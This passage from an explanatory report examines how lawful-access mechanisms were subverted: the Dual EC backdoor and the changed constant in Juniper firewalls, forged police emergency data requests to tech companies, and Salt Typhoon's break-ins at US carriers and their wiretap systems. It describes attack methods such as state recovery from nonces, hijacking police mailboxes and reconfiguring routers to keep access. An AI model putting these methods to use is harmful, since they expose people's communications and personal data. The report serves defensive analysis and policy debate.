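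The NSA has never admitted to a backdoor. Threatpost's *NSA Official* reported that Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, called its failure to drop support for Dual EC "regrettable". In a letter posted by Reyzin (2015), a group of cryptographers replied that Wertheimer had never directly denied that a backdoor existed. The case against the agency is strong but circumstantial. The NSA chose Q, blocked a safer way of choosing it and paid for the generator's adoption, but nobody outside the agency has shown that it holds e.

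### What Juniper built in 2008

Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices, in October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. When the Snowden reports revived the concern in 2013, the company told customers they were safe. It said that it had generated its own curve points instead of using NIST's, and that ScreenOS used Dual EC only to feed a second generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers the software used.

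After the 2015 announcement, Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered ScreenOS to test these claims in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). Juniper did use its own Q, but that helps only if nobody knows the corresponding e, and Juniper has never shown how it chose Q. NIST's standard included a procedure for generating points that outsiders could verify, but Juniper does not appear to have followed it.

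The second safeguard, which would have defeated the attack by hiding raw Dual EC output from observers, did not work. ScreenOS filled a 32-byte space in memory with Dual EC output to feed X9.31. A loop was supposed to overwrite that space with X9.31's output, eight bytes at a time, using a counter to track its progress. But the routine that fed X9.31 used the same counter and left it at 32, the value at which the loop stops. The loop never ran, so the software passed on the raw Dual EC output still in memory. Several experienced researchers suspected a bug in this routine but did not find it before one of their peers, Willem Pinckaers, pointed it out on Twitter.

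An eavesdropper could get that output from VPN handshakes. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other an unencrypted nonce and picks a secret random number, which it uses to agree on an encryption key. On a NetScreen device, the same generator produced both the nonce and the secret number. Someone who knew e could use the nonce to recover the generator's state, run the generator forward to the secret number, calculate the key and decrypt the connection.

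Juniper made several other changes in the same release that happened to make this practical. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the study, lists them.

| | Before (ScreenOS 6.1) | After (ScreenOS 6.2) | What it gave someone who knew e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 alone | Dual EC feeding X9.31 | A source they could predict |
| Loop counter | Used by the loop only | Shared with the feeding routine | Raw Dual EC output |
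| Feeding of X9.31 | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Raw output every time |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Enough output to recover the state |
| Nonce timing | Made when needed | Made in advance, usually before the secret number | Decryption from a single connection |

A 20-byte nonce would by itself have made the attack impractical. An attacker would have had to guess 96 bits of the x-coordinate instead of 16, and guessing 96 bits is far beyond any computer. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in nonces longer than 20 bytes.

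The changes are convenient enough to raise suspicion, but some may be innocent. The researchers found that Dual EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, so Juniper had a reason to prepare nonces in advance. They attribute the result to a mixture of deliberate design decisions, accidents and oversights by Juniper's developers, and say they cannot tell from the firmware alone how the decisions came about.

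To test the attack, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew e, and recorded three VPN connections in different configurations. They decrypted each one from its own traffic, though one configuration also required the password that the two ends shared, which the researchers already knew. A real eavesdropper would have had to guess it, so a strong password would have kept that connection safe.

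### The change of 2012, and a separate password

Sometime before August 2012, intruders made two small changes to Juniper's source code. They replaced the x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in the self-test that checks the generator's output. Juniper then distributed the intruders' Q to its customers in ordinary software updates until December 2015. Any e known for Juniper's original Q no longer worked on updated devices, but the e for the new Q did. The intruders presumably knew the new e, since they would have had little reason to make the change otherwise.

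Juniper was therefore shipping somebody else's curve points when it assured customers in October 2013 that it used its own. Its first repair, in December 2015, put back the original Q but left Dual EC in place. This shut out the intruders but restored access for anyone who knew the secret number corresponding to the original Q. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC altogether only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

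The company disclosed a second, unrelated backdoor at the same time. Somebody had added a master password to the login code that let anyone who typed it take control of a NetScreen device as an administrator. Checkoway and colleagues traced it to a release from April 2013. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) dates it to 2014, which is hard to reconcile with the release history, although Checkoway and colleagues warn that their own sources for dates do not agree exactly.

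The password was a cruder tool. Anyone who found it in the firmware could use it, and logging in with it left a small record that a skilled intruder would have had to delete. The new Q was also in the firmware, but only someone who knew e could use it, and decrypting recorded traffic left no trace on the device. Juniper said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting either flaw, according to a Reuters story in Fortune (2015). That is weak reassurance about the decryption, which the company's own advisory warned could not be detected.

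### Who wanted Dual EC, and who changed the key

Juniper told Congress that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but would not name the customer. It also said that nobody involved in the decision still worked at the company, according to SecurityWeek.

Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the customer was the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees who had taken part in the decision or heard about it from colleagues. They said the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts and that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

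This would explain why Juniper adopted a slow generator that experts had publicly condemned, but not why it used its own Q. If the Pentagon wanted the NSA to be able to read NetScreen traffic, the standard Q would have been enough, unless the NSA also supplied Juniper's Q. If the Pentagon only wanted its supplier to follow a federal standard, a private Q was an odd choice, because NIST advised against using one and refused to certify products that did. That rule may be why Juniper left Dual EC out of its application for federal certification. Members of Congress later asked about the omission.

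Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. In 2012 the group stole a copy of the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. Juniper noticed the theft but thought the hackers were after trade secrets. It did not realise that they soon came back and changed the code on a server where the company prepared new releases. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* noted in January 2021 that the US government had never publicly assessed who was responsible.

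In June 2020 three senators, led by Ron Wyden, and 13 members of the House sent Juniper eight questions, which *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020) reproduces. The lawmakers asked who had generated Juniper's Q and how, and why the company had lengthened its nonces. In its reply that July, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" and did not mention Q or the nonces. It also told Congress that it had never investigated why it installed Dual EC, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

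In January 2021, Wyden and colleagues asked the NSA whether it had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use the generator or different values of P and Q, according to the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch's *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*. NSA officials had told Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC, but the agency later said it could not find the report. In September 2021, Wyden told Bloomberg that the NSA had refused to answer his questions. Nobody has publicly established who chose Juniper's original Q, whether anyone kept the matching number, or whose traffic the intruders read.

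### One constant was enough

Juniper maintained in its 2020 letter that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers who studied the firmware, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the hackers did not use Dual EC to break into Juniper. But once inside, they modified it to enable their spying.

People who can rewrite a firewall's software can do damage without the NSA's help, as the master password shows, but Dual EC made one kind of damage very easy to do and very hard to see. The intruders in Athens wrote some 6,500 lines of code and still exposed themselves through a fault in an update. Juniper's intruders changed a constant and its test answer. The new output looked as random as the old, so no customer or laboratory could have noticed the change by testing the output. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a mechanism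 to a product without one would generally take far more invasive changes, with a greater risk of discovery.

Much of the argument over exceptional access, meaning a way for authorities to read encrypted data, has concerned whether a government can keep its decryption key secret. If the NSA or anyone else held the key for Juniper's original Q, they could have kept it secret and still lost access, because the intruders changed Q, the public constant that determined which key worked. A government that wanted to keep such access to itself would have to protect that constant in every release of the software, on the manufacturer's computers. The same would apply to an access mechanism in an AI chip if it relied on a stored public key. A self-test stored alongside the constant adds little protection, since anyone who can change the constant can also change the test.

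## Forged police requests to technology companies, 2021–26

Since at least 2021, hackers have obtained people's private data from technology companies by posing as police officers and asking for it. They need a stolen or bought police email account and a believable story about a life in danger. Unlike the intruders in Athens and at Juniper, they don't have to alter software, and they never touch interception equipment. They usually get customers' personal details rather than their messages or calls.

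### The emergency data request

American police normally need a subpoena or a warrant to find out who owns an account or which internet addresses a phone has used. If someone may be about to die or suffer serious harm, police can instead send a company an emergency data request, which needs no court order. The officer declares that the case is urgent, and the company decides whether to hand over the data. Companies usually have no legal duty to comply but generally do, according to *Tech giants duped into giving up clients’ personal data*, an April 2022 Bloomberg story in BusinessWorld.

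Emergency requests are therefore not strictly a mandated access path. But they go to departments that also answer compulsory demands, which can be forged too. KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a security news site, found that companies typically comply with a subpoena or warrant if the documents look right and the sender's email address ends in a real police domain. An emergency request doesn't require those documents, so the company can check only the address.

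Staff have good reasons to answer quickly. Allison Nixon, chief research officer of the security firm Unit 221B, told Bloomberg that such teams had often "quietly saved lives" because they were free to respond at once. A company that refuses a genuine request may share the blame for a death, but accepting a forged one exposes a customer, and the company may never find out.

Emergency requests are common. The table uses figures from the transparency reports of Apple, Meta and Verizon. The South China Morning Post's *Apple, Meta gave customer data to hackers posing as law enforcement officials*, another Bloomberg story, reported Apple's and Meta's figures, and KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported Verizon's.

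| Company | Period | Emergency requests | Average per day | Share answered with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | July–December 2020 | 1,162 | 6 | 93% |
| Meta | January–June 2021 | 21,700 | 120 | 77% |
| Verizon | July–December 2023 | more than 36,000 | about 200 | about 90% (of all police demands) |

Verizon could presumably make 200 phone calls a day, but the number of possible senders is a harder problem. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police organisations, and there are tens of thousands worldwide. Apple's 1,162 requests came from 29 countries. An employee may have to decide within the hour whether a stranger works for a small police force abroad and really sent the email.

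### Apple, Meta and the Recursion Team

In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged emergency requests, three people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg. Apple referred reporters to its guidelines, under which it may contact the requesting officer's supervisor. Meta said it had worked with law enforcement on the case. Discord confirmed that it had also complied with a forged request, and Bloomberg later reported that Google, Snap and Twitter had done so too. Google said it had uncovered a fraudulent request in 2021 and identified a suspect.

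The Discord case shows most clearly how the usual check fails. Early in 2022, someone sent the messaging platform a forged request for the internet address history of accounts linked to the phone number of an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord confirmed that the request came from a genuine police account and supplied the data. It later learned that a hacker had taken over the police account.

Some hackers got such accounts by trying passwords that officers had used on other websites and that earlier breaches had exposed. Others broke into a police force's website and used that access to create email accounts for officers who did not exist. A hijacked mailbox could also contain genuine legal requests for the hackers to copy. In 2022 the head of another security firm, Resecurity, told Bloomberg that criminal marketplaces sold police email accounts for $10 to $50.

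Investigators connected some of the 2021 forgeries with a group called the Recursion Team. Its founder, a 14-year-old in the United Kingdom, offered an Argentine government email account for $150 in March 2021, and in April advertised a "warrant/subpoena service" at $100 to $250 per request. Some members later joined Lapsus$, a gang that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

Lapsus$ also sent forged emergency requests to mobile phone carriers, according to a US government review board cited in Tech Newsday's *Ditch SMS-based MFA, urges board investigating Lapsus$ gang’s successful attacks*. Some of the personal details it obtained helped the gang persuade carriers to move a victim's number to a phone it controlled. It could then intercept the victim's calls and text messages, including the codes that protect email and bank accounts.

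### Harassment and extortion

Bloomberg's sources, who included four federal law enforcement officials, said the hackers used the names, home addresses and IP addresses they obtained to break into the accounts of women and minors, or to befriend them, and then pressed them for sexual images. If a victim refused, the attackers might publish the family's address and phone numbers, or report a fake emergency so that armed police went to the victim's home or school. In a few cases they made victims carve the attacker's name into their skin. Nobody knew how often the extortion had begun with a forged request, because companies could not tell how many such requests they had answered.

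One group, ViLE, is better documented because federal prosecutors charged two of its members, Sagar Steven Singh and Nicholas Ceraolo, in March 2023. ViLE collected people's personal information and made them pay to keep it off a public website. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two Men Charged for Breaching Federal Law Enforcement Database*, Ceraolo took over a Bangladeshi police official's email account in February 2022. He told a social media company that one of its users had taken part in "child extortion" and had threatened Bangladeshi officials. The company gave him the user's address, email address and telephone number.

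Ceraolo used the same account to try to deceive a gaming platform, but its employees recognised the fraud and discussed it publicly. He then had an associate pose as an American police officer and send a forged subpoena to one of the platform's suppliers, asking for details about the people who ran the platform. The supplier did not provide the details.

The two men also used an officer's stolen password to enter a federal portal that shares intelligence with local police. The portal belonged to the Drug Enforcement Administration and gave access to 16 federal databases, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Within a day, Singh threatened a victim's family, quoting the victim's social security number and home address. In 2025 Singh was sentenced to 27 months in prison and Ceraolo to 25 for conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and aggravated identity theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's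 Office's *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft*. The stolen police login was more useful to them than a stolen police email account because they could search the portal directly, without going through a company employee.

### A market in police accounts

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, a notice to industry dated 4 November 2024, warned that criminals were probably breaking into American and foreign government email accounts and using them to send forged requests to American companies. The bureau had noticed an increase in forum posts on the subject that August. One seller offered ".gov" accounts, guidance on making requests and real stolen subpoenas, and another charged $100 for lessons.

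The sellers did not always succeed. In March 2024, one posted pictures of a request to PayPal, forged to look as if it were made under a mutual legal assistance treaty, which countries use to help with each other's investigations. The request cited a child trafficking case, with a case number and a legal code, but PayPal rejected it.

Prices had risen since 2021. A seller who claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries was asking $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request, about ten times what the British teenager had charged, and offered a refund if the company refused. Two advertisements are thin evidence, but the increase would be consistent with companies having become harder to fool.

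Companies can still be fooled. In September 2026 the British financial company Revolut confirmed that it had given customer data to fraudsters who wrote from a genuine government agency's domain. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) reported that many of the targets were wealthy people in the cryptocurrency business. Notices to customers listed copies of passports and driving licences, selfies used to verify identity, bank statements and transaction histories, far more than the subscriber details that Apple and Meta had released. The fraudsters said they wanted Revolut to pay them not to publish the data.

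### Calling back

The simplest remedy is to call the agency. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, recommended in 2022 that companies make this a rule. The FBI advises companies that doubt a request to contact both the sender and the agency named in it. If a hacker controls the sender's mailbox, only contacting the agency helps. Dataminr, which sells threat intelligence, recommends in its *Cyber Intel Brief* that companies confirm every emergency request through the police department's publicly listed number.

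Calling the agency to confirm a request, if done properly, would probably have stopped most of the forgeries described here. The check fails if the employee calls a number given in the request, or if a small police station has nobody on duty who knows the case. It can also fail if hackers control the agency's website and change the phone number listed there. A company that releases nothing until somebody answers will sometimes respond too late in a real emergency.

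### Verified portals

Several large companies have replaced email, at least in part, with portals that require police officers to have an account. Unlike an ordinary inbox, a portal can require a second proof of identity at login and log each account's activity. But someone must still decide whether an applicant is a police officer, now when the account is opened rather than when a request arrives, and that decision could also be wrong.

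Verified government agencies use Google's Law Enforcement Request System to submit and track legal requests for user data, according to Paganini (2025) in *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*. In September 2025 Google confirmed that somebody had created a fraudulent account in the system. The company said that it had disabled the account, that "no requests were made" with it and that nobody had accessed any data, Abrams reports in *Google confirms fraudulent account created in law enforcement portal*. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had boasted of the access on Telegram. According to SC Media's *Fraudulent Google law enforcement portal account deactivated*, the group also claimed to have entered the FBI's eCheck system for background checks, which the FBI had not confirmed.

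According to Google, the hackers got an account through verification but took nothing. Google did not explain in its statement how the account passed, or whether staff would have caught a false request sent from it.

Other companies share a portal run by Kodex, which a former FBI agent, Matt Donahue, founded in 2021. Because they share it, a forger caught at one company cannot simply try the next. Kodex also rates officers by their history of valid requests. It told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that it had handled 1,597 emergency requests in a year and that 485 of them, about 30%, had failed a second check. Kodex has an interest in a high figure because it sells this checking, and some of the failures may have been requests from real officers who could not be confirmed in time. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the 90% of police demands that Verizon answered.

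The disadvantage is that one stolen login may now let an intruder send requests to many companies. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* described screenshots from a compromised Kodex account that showed a page for creating requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Snapchat, Roblox and others. By March 2026 Kodex had more than 100,000 verified police users, according to its announcement *100,000 Strong*, and each of them is a possible target.

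Hackers also attacked Kodex from the outside in October 2025, when they used a forged legal order to convince its domain registrar that it had to seize Kodex's web address. The registrar froze the address, and the portal was offline for almost four hours. Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025) says that the hackers reached no customer data. But when a shared portal goes down, genuine officers have to fall back on email, where forgery is easiest.

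### Signed orders

In July 2021 US senators from both parties introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act*, which would require federal, state and tribal courts to put a digital signature on orders for surveillance, domain seizures and the removal of online content. A digital signature is a code calculated from a document with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if the document has been altered. The sponsors said that forgers had pasted judges' signatures onto orders and used them "to authorize illegal wiretaps", so the weakness affects wiretaps as well as requests for stored data.

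Signatures would make such forgery much harder if courts kept their keys safe and companies checked the signatures. They would not prevent forged emergency requests, which no judge signs. The bill would also cover only American courts, and it had made no progress by December 2023, according to Cryptonewz (2023).

Police officers could digitally sign their requests, but somebody would have to issue keys to every officer entitled to make one and cancel the keys when officers left. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that no validated list of such officers existed and that any list would constantly change. Nicholas Weaver, a security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the only way to fix the system was for the FBI to vouch for all state and local police. He doubted that even this would work, because the bureau would still have to judge in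 real time whether a request really came from a particular small department. The FBI's own systems can also be misused, as in November 2021, when hackers exploited a coding error in its law enforcement portal to send a false alert from a real fbi.gov address to thousands of police agencies.

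## Salt Typhoon: the break-in at American phone carriers

In 2024 investigators in the US discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese state, had broken into several of the largest American telephone and internet companies. At some carriers the intruders reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps and copied material covered by the orders. They also stole call records in bulk and obtained the calls and texts of a small number of people in politics and government.

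Officials have described forensic findings on whether the intruders entered through the wiretap system for only two of the victims. At both, the intruders were already inside the network when they moved to that system. The bulk call records probably came from somewhere else, and how the intruders obtained the politicians' calls is not publicly known. The public evidence therefore does not support the common account that merges the three thefts into one, in which Chinese spies came in through the government's wiretap access and used it to listen to everybody else.

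### What officials have disclosed

The Wall Street Journal broke the story in September 2024, reporting that Salt Typhoon had broken into American internet providers, and in early October it named Verizon, AT&T and Lumen Technologies among the victims, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*. The government's first statement, on 25 October, gave almost no detail. The FBI and CISA, the federal agency that helps companies and public bodies defend their networks, said they were investigating unauthorised access to telecom infrastructure by "actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China".

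On 13 November the FBI and CISA said the intruders had stolen customers' call records from several companies and compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", most of them in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

Officials from the two agencies briefed reporters on 3 December. They had been investigating since late spring and could not yet say that the intruders were gone. A senior FBI official said the hackers' aims were "much broader" than access to the wiretap systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). The same day, CISA (2024) published advice on securing telecom networks, written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

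The next day Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said the campaign had affected at least eight American telecom firms and dozens of countries, as Madhani (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Later that month the White House confirmed a ninth company, which had found the intrusion after reading the government's guidance on what to look for, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Officials have given only rough dates for the first break-ins. In December 2024 they said the campaign had been under way for up to two years. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) also described a two-year intrusion when the FBI made its request the following April. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage System* (2025), an August advisory that agencies from 12 other countries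 also signed, traces the hackers' operations worldwide to at least 2021. However, the advisory covers a cluster of activity that only "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon, so the 2021 date may not apply to the American carriers.

*Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025) reports that the hackers were also in the network of an Army National Guard unit from March to December 2024, where they took administrators' credentials and network diagrams. They then used a stolen diagram to break into a device at another government agency. Canadian authorities reported in 2025 that hackers who were probably from the same group had compromised telecom infrastructure in Canada, according to *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission on China.

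New details were still coming out in 2026. In August a House committee reported on equipment that Chinese state carriers had kept in the United States, and T-Mobile described how it had expelled its intruders. In November Bloomberg reported on the hackers' early reconnaissance.

The published figures for the scale of the campaign count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
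| At least 9 | American telecom companies breached | White House, December 2024, in Cybersecurity Dive |
| About 80 | Providers breached in the US and abroad | Nextgov/FCW, December 2024 |
| More than 600 | Affected companies that the FBI contacted | Simmons, October 2025 |
| More than 1 million | Call records the intruders probably obtained | FBI estimate, in Simmons |
| About 150 | People whose communications the intruders accessed | Press reports, in Nextgov/FCW |

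The 600 companies cannot all be phone carriers, and many may have been customers or suppliers whose devices the hackers used to reach other targets. Besides AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, press reports have named Charter, Windstream and the satellite company Viasat as victims, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

### How the intruders got in and stayed

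The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic within and between networks. Whoever controls a carrier's main routers can copy or divert the traffic passing through them.

The hackers often gained control easily. NSA, CISA and FBI investigators found that the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws. They had not seen the group use a zero-day, which is a flaw the manufacturer does not yet know about. One of the Cisco flaws on the agencies' list dates from 2018. Another, from 2023, let an outsider create an administrator account on a router without logging in. A carrier that had installed its updates would have fixed these flaws.

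The hackers also logged in with administrators' credentials. They guessed some, since certain routers had "cisco" as both the user name and the password, and stole others. At one carrier, according to CyberScoop, they obtained the credentials to an administrator account that could reach more than 100,000 routers. The carrier had presumably given one account so much access for convenience, but it meant that a single stolen login opened a large part of the network.

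The group also moved from one company to the next through the direct connections between their networks. Carriers set up these connections so that their customers can reach one another, and equipment on one side tends to trust equipment on the other. The hackers broke into devices whose owners were of no interest to them if those devices gave them a route to a target.

Once inside, they changed the routers' settings so that they could return. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the hackers added their own addresses to the lists of computers allowed to connect, opened extra ports for remote login, and set up tunnels that carried stolen data out among the ordinary traffic. To get more passwords, they used the routers' built-in recording function to capture traffic from administrators' logins. In at least one case, the key protecting that traffic was stored on the router in a form that is easy to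 reverse. On some routers, they changed the address of the server that checks passwords, so that administrators' login attempts went to a computer the hackers controlled.

These techniques were modest compared with the rogue code in Athens. Salt Typhoon mostly used functions already in the router, and an engineer who compared the settings with an approved copy could have seen many of the changes. But the hackers erased or switched off logs, and many of the breached systems had not been recording enough activity, as Nextgov/FCW reported.

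The agencies warn that the group often breaks into mail servers or administrators' accounts to learn whether anyone has noticed it, and that a partial clean-up may prompt it to entrench itself elsewhere. Vodafone Greece faced a similar problem in 2005, when removing the rogue code alerted the people who had planted it.

The agencies' description covers hackers' activity in many countries and several industries, so some of the techniques may not have been used at AT&T or Verizon. The agencies called the first point of entry "a critical information gap". A person with knowledge of the American intrusions told Nextgov/FCW that the hackers "were not locked into a single playbook".

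Salt Typhoon now looks unlikely to have entered American phone networks through SS7, one suspected route. SS7 is an old protocol that phone networks use to set up calls and texts between them, and outsiders have long been able to abuse it to track phones. A report for CISA warned about its weaknesses in 2022. According to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, a former official told Bloomberg that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers did not use it to break in.

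### The cable at T-Mobile

T-Mobile's account shows how an intruder could exploit the trust between carriers. Jeff Simon, the company's head of security at the time, gave the details to Bloomberg in August 2026, and PhoneArena summarised them. T-Mobile was already on alert because a breach in 2023 had exposed the data of 37 million customers. After its staff learned of Salt Typhoon, they noticed that a router in a California data centre seemed to be communicating suspiciously with another T-Mobile device, but when they checked the router, it was switched off.

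The traffic was coming from a router in Chicago that belonged to another telecom company. Someone had disguised it as the California router so that the second T-Mobile device would accept the connection. That device was in a data centre near T-Mobile's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. One night in November 2024, Simon and three colleagues drove there and cut its cable with scissors. They could have disconnected it remotely, but Simon saw no substitute for physically cutting the cable.

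T-Mobile later restarted the suspect router in isolation to study it, but it was too late to learn anything about the attackers. Shortly after the expulsion, the company had said publicly that its case differed from other carriers'. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024), it denied that hackers had spent a long period inside its systems collecting customers' calls and texts. *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the intruders had reached a limited number of devices at the edge of the network and were exploring ways to go deeper.

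Lists of Salt Typhoon's victims often include T-Mobile with AT&T and Verizon, which is misleading if this account is right. It was also less certain at first who was responsible. In 2024, Bloomberg reported only that the attack shared some characteristics with Salt Typhoon's intrusions, but the 2026 stories treat the group as responsible.

### The wiretap systems

In the first reports, anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers might have gained access to the systems carriers use to answer court-authorised wiretap requests. The sources did not know whether systems for foreign intelligence surveillance were also affected. The official statement in November confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court orders, but did not identify the systems they had copied it from.

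The best public evidence comes from the senior FBI official who spoke to reporters on 3 December. According to Nextgov/FCW, the official said the hackers had entered the systems that carriers run to comply with CALEA, but had not necessarily got in through them first "in all cases". At two victims, forensic analysis showed that the hackers were exploring other parts of the network "before pivoting to the CALEA system and surrounding devices". Officials also told reporters that earlier press stories had wrongly said the hackers were focused on the wiretap system, which was "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*.

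This evidence is weaker than the reconstruction of the Athens case. The official spoke anonymously, the FBI has not published the forensic analysis, and two victims are a minority of the nine. The words "in all cases" also leave open the possibility that the hackers got in through the wiretap system at some carrier. Because the FBI depends on CALEA, it has a reason to play down the law's part in the intrusion. Its reassurance about the point of entry therefore deserves somewhat less weight than its admission that the hackers reached the wiretap system.

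Most of what the hackers did there is unknown. Officials have not said how many carriers' wiretap systems the hackers entered, or whether they copied target lists, metadata, recorded calls or all of these. Officials have described only copying, and have neither reported nor ruled out that the hackers started their own taps.

The official also did not say which systems used under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), if any, were affected. FISA governs spying on foreign powers and their agents. The official pointed out that CALEA systems handle orders under Title I of the act, which allows the government to wiretap such agents inside the United States. Section 702 of the act lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Chinese intelligence could learn a great deal from those records, but no official has said publicly that the hackers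 reached them.

### The call records

The theft of call records is better established, since the FBI and at least one carrier have confirmed it. Officials said in December 2024 that the hackers had "essentially swept up" a huge amount of metadata on calls and texts. A senior FBI official said the hackers had access to records of whom Americans were communicating with, access that Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) called unprecedented. Verizon admitted that the hackers had compromised a "small percentage" of its customers' call records, according to CRN's *Verizon Says It Has 'Contained The Cyber Incident' Linked To China-Based Salt Typhoon*.

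The number of people affected is harder to establish. The FBI estimates that the intruders stole more than one million call records. Simmons notes that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile have 397.1 million users between them and suggests that the campaign could touch almost every American, but that figure counts everyone whose carrier was attacked. One million records would be about one for every 400 users. The FBI's estimate is a minimum, and carriers with poor logs may never know the true total, but it does not support the idea that China has everybody's phone history.

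Neuberger went further, saying that the hackers had the "capability to geolocate millions of individuals, to record phone calls at will". She was describing what their access to the networks would have let them do, not how many people they tracked.

No official has connected the bulk theft with the wiretap systems, and the design of those systems makes a connection unlikely. They handle only communications covered by court orders, so a hacker who copied everything in one would get the metadata of people under surveillance, a tiny share of customers. Carriers keep every customer's call records in other systems for billing and running the network, and would have done so even if Congress had never passed CALEA. The August 2025 advisory lists "customer records and metadata" among the data that the hackers look for at the companies they break into.

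### The calls and texts of political figures

Officials have also confirmed that the hackers obtained the content of calls and texts from a select group of people, mostly associated with the US government. The Record reported that the hackers' targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance, and officials from both 2024 presidential campaigns. In a letter to the Justice Department and the FBI, Senator Grassley also listed members of Kamala Harris's campaign as targets, and wrote that the hackers "allegedly" collected phone call audio and unencrypted text messages.

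The hackers did not necessarily listen to everyone whose phone they targeted. The officials did not publicly say whose conversations the hackers recorded, and the figure of about 150 people comes from press reports. AT&T's description, "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest", is consistent with the official account and equally vague.

How the hackers spied on a presidential candidate matters a good deal to the argument over CALEA. They may have used the carriers' wiretap systems, where an intruder who could enter an order would have needed to do little else. If so, a foreign power spied on the candidate with equipment that the United States required its carriers to install.

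But the hackers may not have needed the wiretap systems. Many routers can copy passing traffic to another port, a function that engineers use to find faults. NSA, CISA and FBI found that the hackers used this function and also recorded traffic from particular customers' networks. Copying traffic this way would have given them any unencrypted texts and calls that crossed those routers. The agencies' advisory does not connect this technique with the politicians' calls, and officials have not publicly endorsed either explanation. The calls are therefore not proof that CALEA made the spying possible, or that it made no difference.

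### What the carriers admitted

AT&T and Lumen declined to comment when the first reports appeared. On 28 December 2024, AT&T acknowledged the attack and said its networks were now clear (Fortune, *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack*, 2024). It said hackers had compromised individuals' information in "relatively few instances" and that it had met its duty to notify those affected. Verizon said it had contained the incident and that an independent security firm had confirmed this (Claims Journal, *AT&T, Verizon Say Networks Now Clear After Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2024). Lumen, also citing an outside forensics firm, told a newspaper that Salt Typhoon was no longer in its network (The Epoch Times, *Telecom Providers Say Networks Are Secure Following Chinese Salt Typhoon Hack*).

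These assurances came less than four weeks after government officials said they could not be certain the hackers had been evicted or predict when they would be. In July 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) wrote to the security firm Mandiant to find out what AT&T's and Verizon's claims were based on. Simmons thought the claims were hard to reconcile with the advisory the agencies issued a month later, which described hackers with "persistent, long-term access to networks".

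The conflict is less direct than it looks, because the advisory covers networks worldwide and does not say that the hackers were still inside AT&T or Verizon. AT&T had also said only that it detected no activity by state hackers "at this time". But a company can detect only what its equipment records, and these intruders deleted logs at companies that had kept too few.

### What a target list is worth to a spy service

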